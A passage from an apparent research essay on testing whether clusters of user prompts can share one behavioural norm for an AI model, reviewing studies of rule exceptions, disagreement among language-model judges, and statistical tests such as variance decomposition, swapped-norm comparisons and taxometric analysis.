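If 2% of the people who ask about getting in shape are recovering from an eating disorder, at least 2% will get the wrong answer. The developer can avoid this only with more information or a different kind of norm. Earlier messages in the conversation may reveal the user's age. Otherwise, the norm could require the model to ask about age and health before recommending a diet, which would slightly annoy the runner but could protect the 17-year-old.

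### Building the representation around a chosen feature

When the decisive fact is in the text, a developer can change which prompts count as close. In a pipeline like Clio's, the easiest way is to change the question the summarizing model answers. If the question were "Who is writing, and could anyone be in danger?", the summary of prompt 4 would mention a child whose father locks them in a room, while the summaries of prompts 1 to 3 would mention parents. The embedding model could stay the same, because it would receive different texts.

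*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) shows that grouping by a chosen feature can produce very different groups from grouping by similarity. Its system observes a person's computer use and has a language model group the observations by what they suggest about the person's motives. For example, someone switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandons a half-written outline. These actions look dissimilar, but together they suggest a person who enjoys setting up systems more than using them. A method that retrieved similar actions could easily miss the connection.

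Raters found the resulting insights much deeper than those of an earlier system, averaging 1.17 against -0.37 on a scale from -3 to 3. They rated accuracy somewhat lower, at 1.30 against 1.72. The researchers don't consider this a real sacrifice, but a wrong guess about a motive could harm the user if it determined which norm they got. The groups also overlap and describe one person at a time. The study therefore supports the idea that a different representation reveals different groups, but not that those groups would be good units for norms.

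Another option is to train the embedding model differently. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of training matters. One of their models came in two versions, one of which was also trained on sentence pairs that people had labeled as implying or contradicting each other. That version separated safe from unsafe prompts worse than the other, with a normalized similarity of 0.73 against 0.68. Training on general logical relations evidently didn't teach the model which differences matter for safety. A developer who wanted the embeddings to separate children from parents would probably have to train the model on examples of that difference.

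Even an embedding that registers the right feature may not produce the right clusters if the feature is rare. Suppose that k-means could split a cluster of $n$ prompts into two groups, with shares $p$ and $1-p$ and with centers a distance $\delta$ apart. The split would reduce the total squared distance by

$$n\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

If one message in 1,000 comes from a child, separating the children's messages from the parents' reduces the k-means total by about $0.001\,n\delta^2$, while splitting the cluster into equal halves by topic reduces it by $0.25\,n\delta^2$. The two splits would reduce the total equally only if the children's messages were nearly 16 times as far from the parents' as the topic halves are from each other. In the weighted distance, this would require giving the writer's identity about 250 times its usual weight.

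Relatedly, Hahn and Chater describe experiments showing that a feature's importance to people's sense of similarity depends on the set of things they compare. Whether an animal is real hardly matters when people compare ordinary mammals, since all of them are real, but it matters a good deal once the set includes unicorns and mermaids. Likewise, a panel that saw only parents' messages would have no reason to think about who was writing.

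When someone already knows that a rare feature is important, it is simpler to have a language model pick out the messages that have it, as in *Policy Maps*, and to cluster only the rest. Messages from children in danger would then get their own norm without having to form a cluster. Hahn and Chater point out a similar trade-off in computer systems that reason from legal cases. The more the designers know in advance about which features matter, the less they need the cases.

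Relevant features that nobody has thought of are still difficult to handle, which Hahn and Chater call the "new feature" problem. In their example, a court refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim, although he met every condition in the rules of inheritance. Similarly, if the parent in prompt 6 added that the four-year-old has kidney disease, the usual advice about ibuprofen could be harmful. A summary that covered only the writer and any danger at home might omit the disease.

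## Does one norm fit every member of a cluster?

To test this directly, researchers would have to show people the prompts in a machine-made cluster and ask whether the cluster's norm is right for each one. There may be no published experiment that does this. Developers of clustering software such as Clio and RAILS have checked the clusters' topics or their agreement with human categories, but not norms. The closest experiments on norms used only three prompts, situations that researchers had invented, or language models in place of people.

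### Values from other people's scenarios

In the moral graph trial, each of the 500 participants picked one of three scenarios, about abortion, homework or the January 6 weapons, and worked out a value for it with GPT-4. Klingefjord and colleagues then showed them values cards from all three scenarios and asked which would be wise to apply in the scenario they had picked. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two.

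Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize. They argue that if the cards had depended on the details of one scenario, participants would have chosen only cards from their own scenario.

The equal percentages could just as easily mean that the three scenarios didn't separate the values at all. If a value written for a quarrel about homework suits a question about abortion just as well, the boundary between the two makes no difference to which values apply. The cards may also be so general that they suit almost any conversation, which would produce equal percentages too.

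The sample was probably large enough to detect a large difference. If all 500 people saw six cards, half of them from their own scenario, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points. The bigger problem is how the software selected the cards. It took the 12 cards chosen at the highest rate when shown and the 12 newest, ranked them by embedding distance to the participant's own value, and showed the closest six. Someone who had written about a child's curiosity therefore saw cards about similar values, whichever scenario the cards came from. That person would rarely have seen a card about describing a riot accurately, which is the sort of card that could have revealed a difference between the scenarios.

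Each scenario was also a single prompt, so the trial can't show whether a value that suits the homework question would suit other parents' questions about homework, let alone a message like prompt 4, from the child in the locked room.

### Exceptions to familiar rules

Researchers who study exceptions to moral rules keep the rule fixed and vary the case. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, did this with the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and analyzed answers from the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a line at either a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (seven) or airport security (six). The deli scenarios included a customer who needed a new spoon because he had dropped his and one who wanted to buy a second soda. Participants said whether it was OK for the person to go ahead without waiting.

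All 25 scenarios have the same topic and the same rule, so a cluster called "cutting in line" would easily pass a check of its title and members. But approval rose gradually from one scenario to the next, with no clean split between forbidden and permitted cases. Awad and colleagues considered adding one exception to the rule, "cutting is allowed only when you are not requesting the main service", which would let the man with the spoon through and stop the one who wants a soda. This still left much of the variation unexplained. For example, a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar is asking for the main service, but most people would let that customer go first.

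Participants also rated how much each cut would help or hurt the people involved, and how everyone would fare if all people in that situation did the same. The last rating correlated most strongly with the verdicts. This is some evidence that ordinary people use a test close to universalizability when they decide whether a case is an exception.

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) introduce MoralExceptQA, a test for language models with 148 short cases under three rules. They made up the third rule, which is for a summer camp. The table shows in how many cases most people would allow the exception, with one example from each end of the range.

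| Rule | Cases | Most people allow it | A case few allow | A case most allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | 66 | 50% | The person's flight leaves in three hours (5% say yes) | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar (88%) |
| No interfering with property | 54 | 20% | Hank gets $100 to break all his neighbor's windows (3%) | A stranger will kill Hank's son unless he paints over a mural by the neighbor's daughter (87%) |
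| No cannonballing into the pool | 28 | 50% | The splash would hit the children's art (32%) | A bee is attacking the child (70%) |

For the property rule, the researchers combined offers from $100 to $1 million, plus the threat to the son, with damage ranging from a repainted mailbox to a demolished house. For the pool rule, they varied the camp's reason, which was to keep splashes off the art in some versions and to keep noise away from the art class in others. A very small child who jumps in quietly but makes a big splash defeats only the first purpose. A cluster of such messages could therefore share one title and one rule but need opposite answers, depending on a reason the user may not have mentioned.

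These results are good evidence that a rule for a recognizable type of situation can have many misfits, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many to expect. The researchers chose cases near the limits of each rule, whereas most ordinary cases, such as someone buying a sandwich at a deli, are well within them. So the 39% of cases in which most people would break the rule is probably far above the share of misfits in an ordinary cluster. The participants were also all Americans.

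Language models handled these cases badly in 2022. InstructGPT scored 54 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy (F1), where random guessing scored 49, and nearly all of its errors came from sticking to the rule. Jin and colleagues raised the score to 64 by first asking the model about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose. Those scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on the 2022 result.

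*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested exceptions on a different task, in which six recent models judged Korean support conversations against written rules. In 36 cases, the client described the situation covered by an exception only indirectly. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading of the rule. GPT-5.4 nano applied the rule literally about 90% of the time, and two Gemini models did so about half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 78% of verdicts when the rule was in Korean and 65% when it was in English.

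This matters for exceptions such as "unless the writer is the one being punished", which would cover prompt 4 as written. But another frightened child might only ask how long a person can safely stay in a room without water, and a model that reads the exception literally could fail to apply it to that message.

### The same rule and several interpreters

Developers already apply written rules to very large numbers of prompts, often using a language model to judge whether an answer complies. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare this with how courts apply statutes. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a list of statements used to train the model, and turned each into a rule of the form "Your response must...". Five open models then judged whether the responses in 1,000 real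 conversations complied.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five judges dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one about recognizing a right to universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the share was above 85%. These figures make the judges look more divided than they were, because a single dissenter is enough for a conversation to count. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict in only 13% of conversations, about half of the conversations would have at least one dissenter.

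He and colleagues also measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $p$ of the interpreters call a response compliant, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of four to one gives 0.72.

They tried two remedies from the law. The first was to tell every judge to interpret the rules the same way, such as narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. This usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, but the instruction that worked best differed from rule to rule. The second was to rewrite the rules, which had a much larger effect. A rule that responses must "discourage and oppose torture", slavery and other cruelty had an average entropy of 0.265. This fell to 0.027 when the rule was changed to require that responses not promote or condone these things. Four other rewritten rules also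 ended below 0.1. In the second test, a single model played all the interpreters, following 12 different instructions, so agreement may be weaker among models from different companies.

The rewriting probably worked in part because the old rule covered conversations that had nothing to do with torture. If a user asks for a pancake recipe, an ordinary answer doesn't oppose torture, and judges can reasonably disagree about whether it has to. But it plainly doesn't condone torture, so everyone can agree that it passes the new rule. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. However, almost every answer passes the new rule, and He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended.

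This is mildly encouraging for clusters. If much of the disagreement comes from applying rules to irrelevant prompts, a norm that covers only messages about discipline should be easier to apply consistently than one that covers everything. However, He et al. used a random sample of conversations, so they didn't test this.

Judges also disagree when they apply longer documents. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models check 5,000 responses against the full 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.42.

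In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it factually inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most to different interpretations rather than oversight. But they generated their prompts to force a choice between two values, so agreement on everyday prompts should be higher.

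Agreement among judges can also hide a norm that gives too little guidance. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some then suggested other ways to stay safe, while others offered no alternatives. The judges found every answer compliant, although the difference would matter a great deal to a user in danger.

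Some of the disagreement comes from models contradicting their own earlier verdicts rather than from differences in interpretation. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares these two sources of variation for principles that models use to choose the better of two responses.

| Question | Agreement between different models | Agreement between runs of one model |
|---|---|---|
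| Does the principle apply here? | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| If so, which response does it favor? | 72.2% | 80.5% |

Different readings of the principles seem to explain less of the disagreement between models than the substantial part the paper attributes to them. Rerunning one model already produces 13 of the 17 points of disagreement on the first question and nearly 20 of the 28 on the second. Differences between models mattered more in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*. Five of its six models were very consistent with themselves, with a kappa of at least 0.85, but the average kappa between models from different companies was only 0.55 for Korean rules and 0.71 for English ones. Having the models write out their reasons first raised those averages to 0.64 and 0.78.

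A developer who uses models as judges to look for misfits needs to know how often the models contradict themselves. If a judge wrongly rejects a suitable norm 15% of the time, a cluster with no misfits will appear to have a fit of 0.85. The developer also needs to check norms in combination, because *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models' verdicts under a full set of rules can conflict with their verdicts under each rule alone.

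Narrow questions produce much better agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judged whether a response contained one specific fault from a list. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and a language model agreed with them 86.7% of the time. But this measures whether a response complies with a norm, which is different from whether the norm fits the prompt. Everyone could correctly agree that telling the child in prompt 4 to respect her father's limits complies with the discipline norm, even though that norm is wrong for her.

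*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing fit because it compares principles with people's choices. It uses two datasets in which human annotators picked the better of two responses. GPT-4o then judged which response each of 21 principles favored. The principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs. But when at least one principle favored a response and none opposed it, the annotators preferred the other response 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other.

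These choices may not be arbitrary, although Buyl and colleagues call them that, because the annotators weren't working from these 21 principles. They may have noticed something in the conversation that the principles don't cover, or GPT-4o may have misapplied a principle. GPT-4o's choices went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but this isn't an independent check because GPT-4o also determined what the principles favored.

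### Unclear prompts and divided judges

When people reject a norm for a prompt, splitting the cluster helps only if that prompt really differs from the others, as prompt 4 does.

In other cases the prompt is unclear. Suppose the norm for trouble at school is "Help the parent get the child back to class". Prompt 12 doesn't say why the girl begs not to go back, so judges who imagine that someone is hurting her will reject the norm, while those who imagine that she dreads a test may accept it. Most of them would probably agree if they knew the reason. The model should therefore ask the parent what the girl is afraid of. Moving the prompt to another cluster wouldn't help.

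People may also disagree when the facts are clear, as they would about hiding the tablet in the boy's yogurt (prompt 8). The developer then has to decide whose view the model should follow, or have it explain both, because neither a new cluster nor another question to the parent will settle the disagreement.

The norm-fit score can't separate the last two situations, because both can produce a score of 0.5. Asking the same people again helps. Let $p_i$ be the chance that person $i$ calls the norm right on any one occasion, and let $\bar p$ be the average over $m$ people. The total variation in their verdicts then has two parts:

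$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(1-p_i)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first part measures how much individuals waver, and the second measures how much they differ from each other. If all 20 people are undecided and answer yes or no at random, the first part is 0.25 and the second is 0. If ten always say yes and ten always say no, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.25. A steady split doesn't prove moral disagreement, though, because people can also stick to different guesses about a missing fact.

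Awad and colleagues' results can't be divided up this way because each participant judged each scenario only once. The researchers suspect that some of the variation came from different ideas about what a line is for. One person may think a deli's main service is selling food, while another includes anything the cashier provides. Half of the participants rated the consequences before giving their verdicts and half afterward, and the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios, so people weren't simply failing to think about the consequences.

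*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) most clearly separates careless judging from real differences in interpretation. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules prescribed how to grade, all 29 graders agreed well, with an alpha of 0.75. Where the rules did not cover how to grade, the examiners split between two internally consistent views of how much a missing key citation should count. Whoever writes the rules could fill that gap, but would first have to decide which view was right.

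Of the 26 models, 22 gave grades in or near the range of the majority, and none consistently took the minority view. This shows that a large panel of models can look nearly unanimous on a question that divides qualified people. The majority was only two examiners, so the result doesn't show which reading is more common among examiners in general. If a developer asked 26 models about the tablet in the yogurt and nearly all of them agreed, that would be weak evidence that the public agrees.

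Another way to separate hesitation from opposition is to let judges say that they can't tell. The annotators and models in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) had this option when they answered questions about court opinions. Most disagreements between models and people seemed to come from a model's reluctance to commit rather than from an opposite reading. The models and the annotators also hesitated over the same kinds of question. If they could only have answered yes or no, as in the study of lines, that hesitation would have looked like opposition.

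More detailed rules can remove much of the ambiguity. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that when panels of language models applied detailed written definitions of each category to real conversations, disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. Most of the remaining disagreements involved ambiguous cases in which more than one provision applied and the written rules didn't specify what to assume about the user's intent. The paper recommends specific rulings for such cases. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues, however, that broad principles never determine in advance how to weigh them against each other in borderline cases, so someone must keep interpreting them. Both can be true because a ruling on known cases may not resolve unfamiliar ones.

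The models in the labeling study also followed the written definitions more faithfully than human annotators, who tended to substitute intuition for the rules. The paper treats this as a human weakness, which is reasonable when the aim is to label conversations consistently but would be a mistake in a study of norm fit. A person who reads prompt 4, sets the discipline norm aside and says that the child needs help has noticed that the norm doesn't fit the prompt, which a judge who followed the norm more strictly would miss.

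## Tests that could tell a moral distinction from an arbitrary boundary

The missing experiment, in which people judge norms on the prompts in machine-made clusters, would need only a few hundred prompts and a few dozen judges for a useful start. Each of the five tests below can expose a different fault, so a partition may pass some and fail others. Figures in the worked examples are invented unless a source is named.

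### Trying a norm on new prompts

A panel reads some of a cluster's prompts and writes a norm. Other people then judge whether the norm is right for prompts the panel never saw. Hoyle and colleagues' label and fit steps provide a template for this test. They also included a review of kitchen sponges among the documents to catch careless participants. A message about sponges could serve the same purpose here, because anyone who judges "firm, fair limits" to be the right norm for it isn't reading the prompts.

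A fit score means little without a comparison. At a minimum, the clusters should score better than a random partition with clusters of the same sizes, which a developer can make by shuffling the cluster labels among the prompts. Von Luxburg describes this baseline for stability scores. Writing norms for many random clusters would take too much of a panel's time. Instead, people can first say what the model should do about each prompt, without seeing any norm. The developer can then score any partition by the share of pairs of prompts in the same cluster that call for the same kind of answer.

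Suppose people want the model to back the parent in prompts 1 to 3, get help for the child in prompt 4, state a fact in prompt 6, and hear the child's side first in the other seven. Then 12 of the 18 pairs that share a cluster, or 67%, call for the same answer. Only 24 of all 66 pairs do, so random partitions into three groups of four would average 36%. The partition does much better than chance, even though the prompt about the child in the locked room is still in the wrong cluster.

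A plain topic partition is a harder rival. If norms written for the developer's clusters fit new prompts no better than norms written for topic clusters, the extra work has added nothing. If the developer's clusters are already based on topic, as Clio's mostly are, the rival should group prompts by who is writing and what is at stake. On the same-judgment view, losing to either rival counts against the partition. On the recognition view, it counts against the partition if panels who read different prompts from the same cluster write norms with nothing in common.

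Some evidence suggests that topic can be a poor guide to which rule applies. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) had a language model rewrite 107 Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged as biased. The model fixed at most 61% of the violations when given the policy passages most similar to each sentence, and 68% when given the rules whose conditions the sentence met. For a sentence calling Hamas a "militant organization", the most similar passage was about describing political movements, but the applicable rule was about attributing disputed descriptions. The gap between the two methods was only eight sentences, and it nearly disappeared on a test of coding style.

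Their method splits each rule into a condition and an action, and panels could do the same. For example, "When a parent asks about a child's misbehavior" is a condition, and "help the parent set firm, fair limits" is an action. Judges who see only the condition can tell that prompt 4 doesn't meet it, without being swayed by how sensible the action sounds.

A vague norm could still score well. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a scoring rule that could help. For each prompt, a language model picks which of two answers better follows a principle, or abstains if the principle isn't relevant. The principle's score is

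$$A = \frac{c}{r+\alpha}$$

where $r$ is the number of relevant cases, $c$ is the number in which the pick matches people's preference, and $\alpha$ is a constant that lowers the scores of rarely relevant principles. A developer would need to have the model abstain also when a norm is too vague to favor either answer, and then count the abstentions. The constant is a problem for rare dangers. With $\alpha = 10$, a norm for endangered children that is right in nine of ten relevant cases scores 0.45, while an ordinary norm that is right in 90 of 100 scores 0.82.

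A low score may also result from the panel writing a bad norm for a good cluster. To check, the developer can have three panels each write a norm from different members of the cluster. If one norm fits new prompts well, and does so again on a further sample, the cluster is probably fine. If all three norms fail on the same prompts, those prompts probably don't belong in the cluster.

### How many prompts and how many judges

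If 5% of a cluster's prompts don't fit, someone who reads ten of them will find none of the misfits 60% of the time. Judges need to read 59 prompts for a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognize every misfit they see. If they recognize only 80%, they need to read 74.

If ten judges each rate 59 prompts per cluster, they give 590 verdicts per cluster, or nearly four million for a partition with 6,700 clusters. A developer would have to test a random sample of clusters, plus every cluster in which a wrong norm could be dangerous.

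The same rate of agreement can result from a bad cluster or a divided public. Suppose ten judges each read the same 20 prompts, and 180 of their 200 verdicts (90%) approve the norm. If all ten judges rejected the same two prompts, that means the cluster is bad. If every prompt had one dissenter, that suggests a divided public, especially if the dissenter is the same person each time.

Splitting the variance by prompt and by judge separates these cases. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if judge $j$ approves the norm for prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, with $n$ prompts and $m$ judges. Let $\bar x_{i\cdot}$ be the average for a prompt, $\bar x_{\cdot j}$ the average for a judge and $\bar x$ the overall average. Then

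$$\bar x(1-\bar x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\bar x_{i\cdot}-\bar x)^2+\frac{1}{m}\sum_j(\bar x_{\cdot j}-\bar x)^2+\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar x_{i\cdot}-\bar x_{\cdot j}+\bar x)^2$$

The three terms are the variance between prompts, the variance between judges, and a remainder.

| Pattern of the 20 rejections | Between prompts | Between judges | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten judges reject the same two prompts | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
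| One judge rejects the norm for all 20 prompts | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Each judge rejects two prompts, and no two judges reject the same one | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Real results will include some random error. Even if the judges rejected one prompt in ten at random, the term for prompts would be about 0.009, so only a clearly larger value suggests that some prompts don't fit.

The remaining disagreement can come from carelessness or from people who object to different prompts for lasting reasons. Asking the same people again helps to distinguish the two. Dropping a few erratic judges probably won't remove the carelessness, because *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* suggests that changes between sessions don't come mainly from a few people.

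It also helps to have judges read each other's reasons. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a dataset in which four people decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same people judged the pooled answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus as errors, the variance between texts (0.55) was much larger than the variance between people (0.09). When they counted only answers later rejected by the person who gave them, the variance was near zero between texts and 1.41 between people. Four people are too few for a precise figure, but the source of disagreement clearly depends on what counts as an error.

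Nine of ten judges might skim prompt 4 and approve the discipline norm, while the tenth writes "the child is the one asking". If the nine accept that reason when they read it, the tenth has found a prompt that doesn't fit. If a judge objects to hiding the tablet in prompt 8 because parents should never deceive a child, and half the others aren't persuaded, the disagreement is probably moral.

More prompts can't make up for too few judges. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated emoji summaries of 290 sentences by eight language models. The usual analysis found 19 of the 28 differences between models significant. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, none was significant. They express the reliability of such a comparison as

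$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{n_r}+\dfrac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_p}+\dfrac{\sigma_{psr}^2}{n_p n_r}}$$

for $n_p$ sentences and $n_r$ raters. Here $\sigma_s^2$ measures real differences between systems, $\sigma_{sr}^2$ measures how much raters favor different systems, $\sigma_{ps}^2$ measures how much the systems' relative quality varies between sentences, and $\sigma_{psr}^2$ is what remains. Only more raters can shrink the term with $\sigma_{sr}^2$. With three raters, no number of sentences would reach the conventional threshold of 0.8, while 27 raters would reach it with the existing sentences. People disagreed unusually strongly about emojis, so 27 isn't a target for norms. But the formula also applies when the "systems" are two partitions and the ratings are of their norms.

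Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found a related error by resampling real ratings of chatbot safety in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored that the same people had rated many conversations, and 0.045 when it accounted for this. A developer who can collect 1,800 verdicts to compare two partitions should probably have 30 judges read the same 60 prompts rather than have three judges read 600. The 600 prompts would be better for finding rare misfits.

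### Trying the neighboring cluster's norm

The swapped-norm test can find cluster boundaries that mark no moral difference. Judges see each prompt with its own cluster's norm and a neighboring cluster's norm, in random order and without the cluster names. A distant cluster's norm serves as a control.

| Own norm | Neighbor's norm | Distant norm | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | The two clusters need different norms |
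| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | The boundary is idle |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | The norms are too vague to test the boundary |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | The prompts are on the wrong side |

The moral graph study had no such control, so its equal percentages for values from the same scenario and from other scenarios could fit either the second or third row.

An idle boundary counts against the partition on the same-judgment view, but on the conventional view the developer may still have a reason to keep it, such as sending medication questions to reviewers with medical training.

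A prompt can also suit two distinct norms. The parent of the boy suspended for fighting may need both to set fair limits and to hear the school's account. Judges would approve both norms, so the developer might wrongly merge the clusters. To prevent this, a model can draft one answer under each norm, and the judges can choose between the answers. The boundary matters to that parent if the drafts differ and most judges prefer one, but not if the drafts hardly differ.

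### Comparing pairs across a boundary

Two clusters may need different norms overall even if the boundary between them is arbitrary. To test the boundary, the developer collects pairs of similar prompts from opposite sides of it and matches each pair with another whose prompts are equally far apart but in the same cluster. Judges who don't know where the boundary is then say whether the model should treat the two prompts in each pair differently.

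Suppose they say yes for 30% of 200 pairs across the boundary and 12% of 200 pairs inside a cluster. The 18-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points, or more if some prompts appear in several pairs, so the boundary seems to follow something people care about. Figures of 14% and 12% would not be good evidence of that. The distances used for matching come from the same embedding model that shaped the clusters, so the developer should repeat the matching with another model.

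Failing this test counts against a developer's claim to have discovered a moral distinction. But the voting age would fail it too, and on the conventional view a rough line can still be a good one. The developer then has to defend the line by the purpose it serves, and should consider a more flexible norm for prompts close to it.

### Types and continua in psychology

Psychologists use taxometric analysis to decide whether people differ in kind or only in degree. Paul Meehl and colleagues developed it, at first to test the idea that vulnerability to schizophrenia marks a distinct type of person. The method uses several measurements, called indicators, that should differ between the supposed types.

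One of its procedures, MAXCOV, sorts people by one indicator, divides the ranking into slices and measures how strongly two other indicators vary together in each slice. If these two are unrelated within each type, their covariance in a slice is

$$p(1-p)\,d_1 d_2$$

where $p$ is the share of people in the slice who belong to one type, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences between the types' averages. The covariance is near zero at the ends of the ranking, where nearly everyone is of the same type, and peaks where the types are evenly mixed. A continuum shouldn't produce such a peak.

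Researchers used to judge these curves by eye. Since 2007, they have been able to compare the real curve with curves from simulated types and simulated continua. If $e_t$ and $e_d$ are its distances from the two kinds of simulated curve, the comparison index is

$$\text{CCFI}=\frac{e_d}{e_d+e_t}$$

Values above 0.55 favor types, values below 0.45 favor a continuum, and those in between are ambiguous.

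The evidence strongly favors continua over types. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) covers 317 findings that used the index. About 76% clearly favored a continuum and 17% clearly favored types. Among 185 findings that did not use the index, 58% favored types, but Haslam and colleagues suspect that many of these were spurious.

The way researchers collect a sample can also create false types. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) simulated a trait with no types. They drew 1,000 people at random and added 1,000 from the top 1%, much as a study might recruit patients separately. The median index was 0.88, and a clustering algorithm also found two groups. Without the separate recruitment, the median was 0.47. A developer would risk the same error by combining a random sample of conversations with ones that safety tools had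 flagged.

Taxometrics might be worth trying on a few important distinctions, such as the one between ordinary family conflict and danger at home. The indicators could be ratings, made by people or models, of how frightened the writer seems, how severe the punishment is, and how much the writer depends on the person described. Single dimensions of an embedding would be poor indicators because nobody knows what they measure. *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity* gives the usual requirements for indicators. Each should separate the types by about 1.25 standard deviations or more, and they should be much less correlated within each type than in the whole sample. If one model makes all the ratings from the same short message, they might well be too correlated within each type. The sample must also contain enough cases. If one message in 1,000 comes from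 a child in danger, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 such messages.

Taxometrics could show whether a developer's boundary follows a gap in the data or divides a continuum, but neither result would settle the moral question. Biological sex is one of the few variables that Haslam and colleagues consider plausibly categorical, but the child being a girl doesn't justify giving the parent in prompt 3 a different answer. ADHD appears to be a continuum, yet Toffalini and colleagues accept that severity and the expected benefit of support can justify a threshold for treatment. Past taxometric research gives some reason to expect a continuum, although prompts may differ from people in this respect.

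### Changing one detail

The most direct way to find out whether a feature matters is to change it and keep everything else the same. For example, a developer could change "My dad locks me in my room" to "My husband locks our son in his room", then record whether people want a different answer and whether the software moves the prompt to another cluster.

Suppose the developer changes who the writer is in 100 prompts, and people then want a different answer to 80 of them. The cluster changes for 12 of those 80 and for three of the other 20. Both rates are 15%, so a prompt is no more likely to change cluster when people want a different answer. On the same-judgment view, this result counts against the partition. So does a spelling mistake or a different first name moving a prompt to another cluster when nobody wants a different answer.

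Some unedited prompts should appear twice as a control. If 10% of verdicts change when people see the same prompt again, and 15% change after an edit, the edit probably accounts for about five percentage points.

Holists would object that a feature can matter in one prompt and not in another, so a few edits may reveal little about the cluster. *Morality on the road*, which varied the agent, the deed and the consequence in stories about traffic, provides some support for this objection. These changes and their combinations explained about 49% of the variation in judgments about an intersection but only 8% in a story about a dog, and 8% is roughly what chance would produce with so many combinations. The developer should therefore make the same edit in many prompts and report the results separately. If the writer's role matters in nearly every prompt about discipline but rarely in questions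 about doses, the developer knows where to draw a boundary. If its effect were unpredictable within every cluster, that would be evidence for the case-by-case view.

Averages over people can hide differences between them. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, participants judged the same action with six different values of one number in the story; 55% always found the action acceptable, 18% never did, and only 27% changed their judgment. From the average alone, it would look as if everyone cared a little about the number. The same people should therefore judge both the original and edited versions of a prompt, with other prompts in between to make the edit less obvious.

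### Counting prompts that get a different norm

The last test applies the stability view to norms instead of clusters. The developer repeats the clustering with other seeds, embedding models and numbers of clusters, has people write norms for the new clusters, and counts the prompts whose guidance changes.

Suppose 120 of 1,000 prompts change clusters, but 90 of them move between clusters whose norms lead to the same answer. Stability scores reflect all 120 moves, but only 30 prompts (3%) get different guidance. That would be a good result unless those 30 included messages like prompt 4. If a third of the prompts got different guidance, the developer could hardly say that the public had chosen the norms.

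Part of any change in guidance between partitions will come from the panels, because two panels can write different norms for the same cluster. The developer can measure this by having two panels write norms for the same partition. If their guidance differs for 4% of prompts, a 5% difference between partitions is weak evidence against the clustering.

The time required is a serious objection, since each new partition into 6,700 clusters would take people another 16,750 hours. But the developer can choose 300 prompts at random and have people write norms only for the clusters that contain them, which takes at most 750 hours per partition. A result of 3% would then have a margin of error of about two points. As with stability scores, a good result wouldn't show that the norms are right.

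### Who the judges should be

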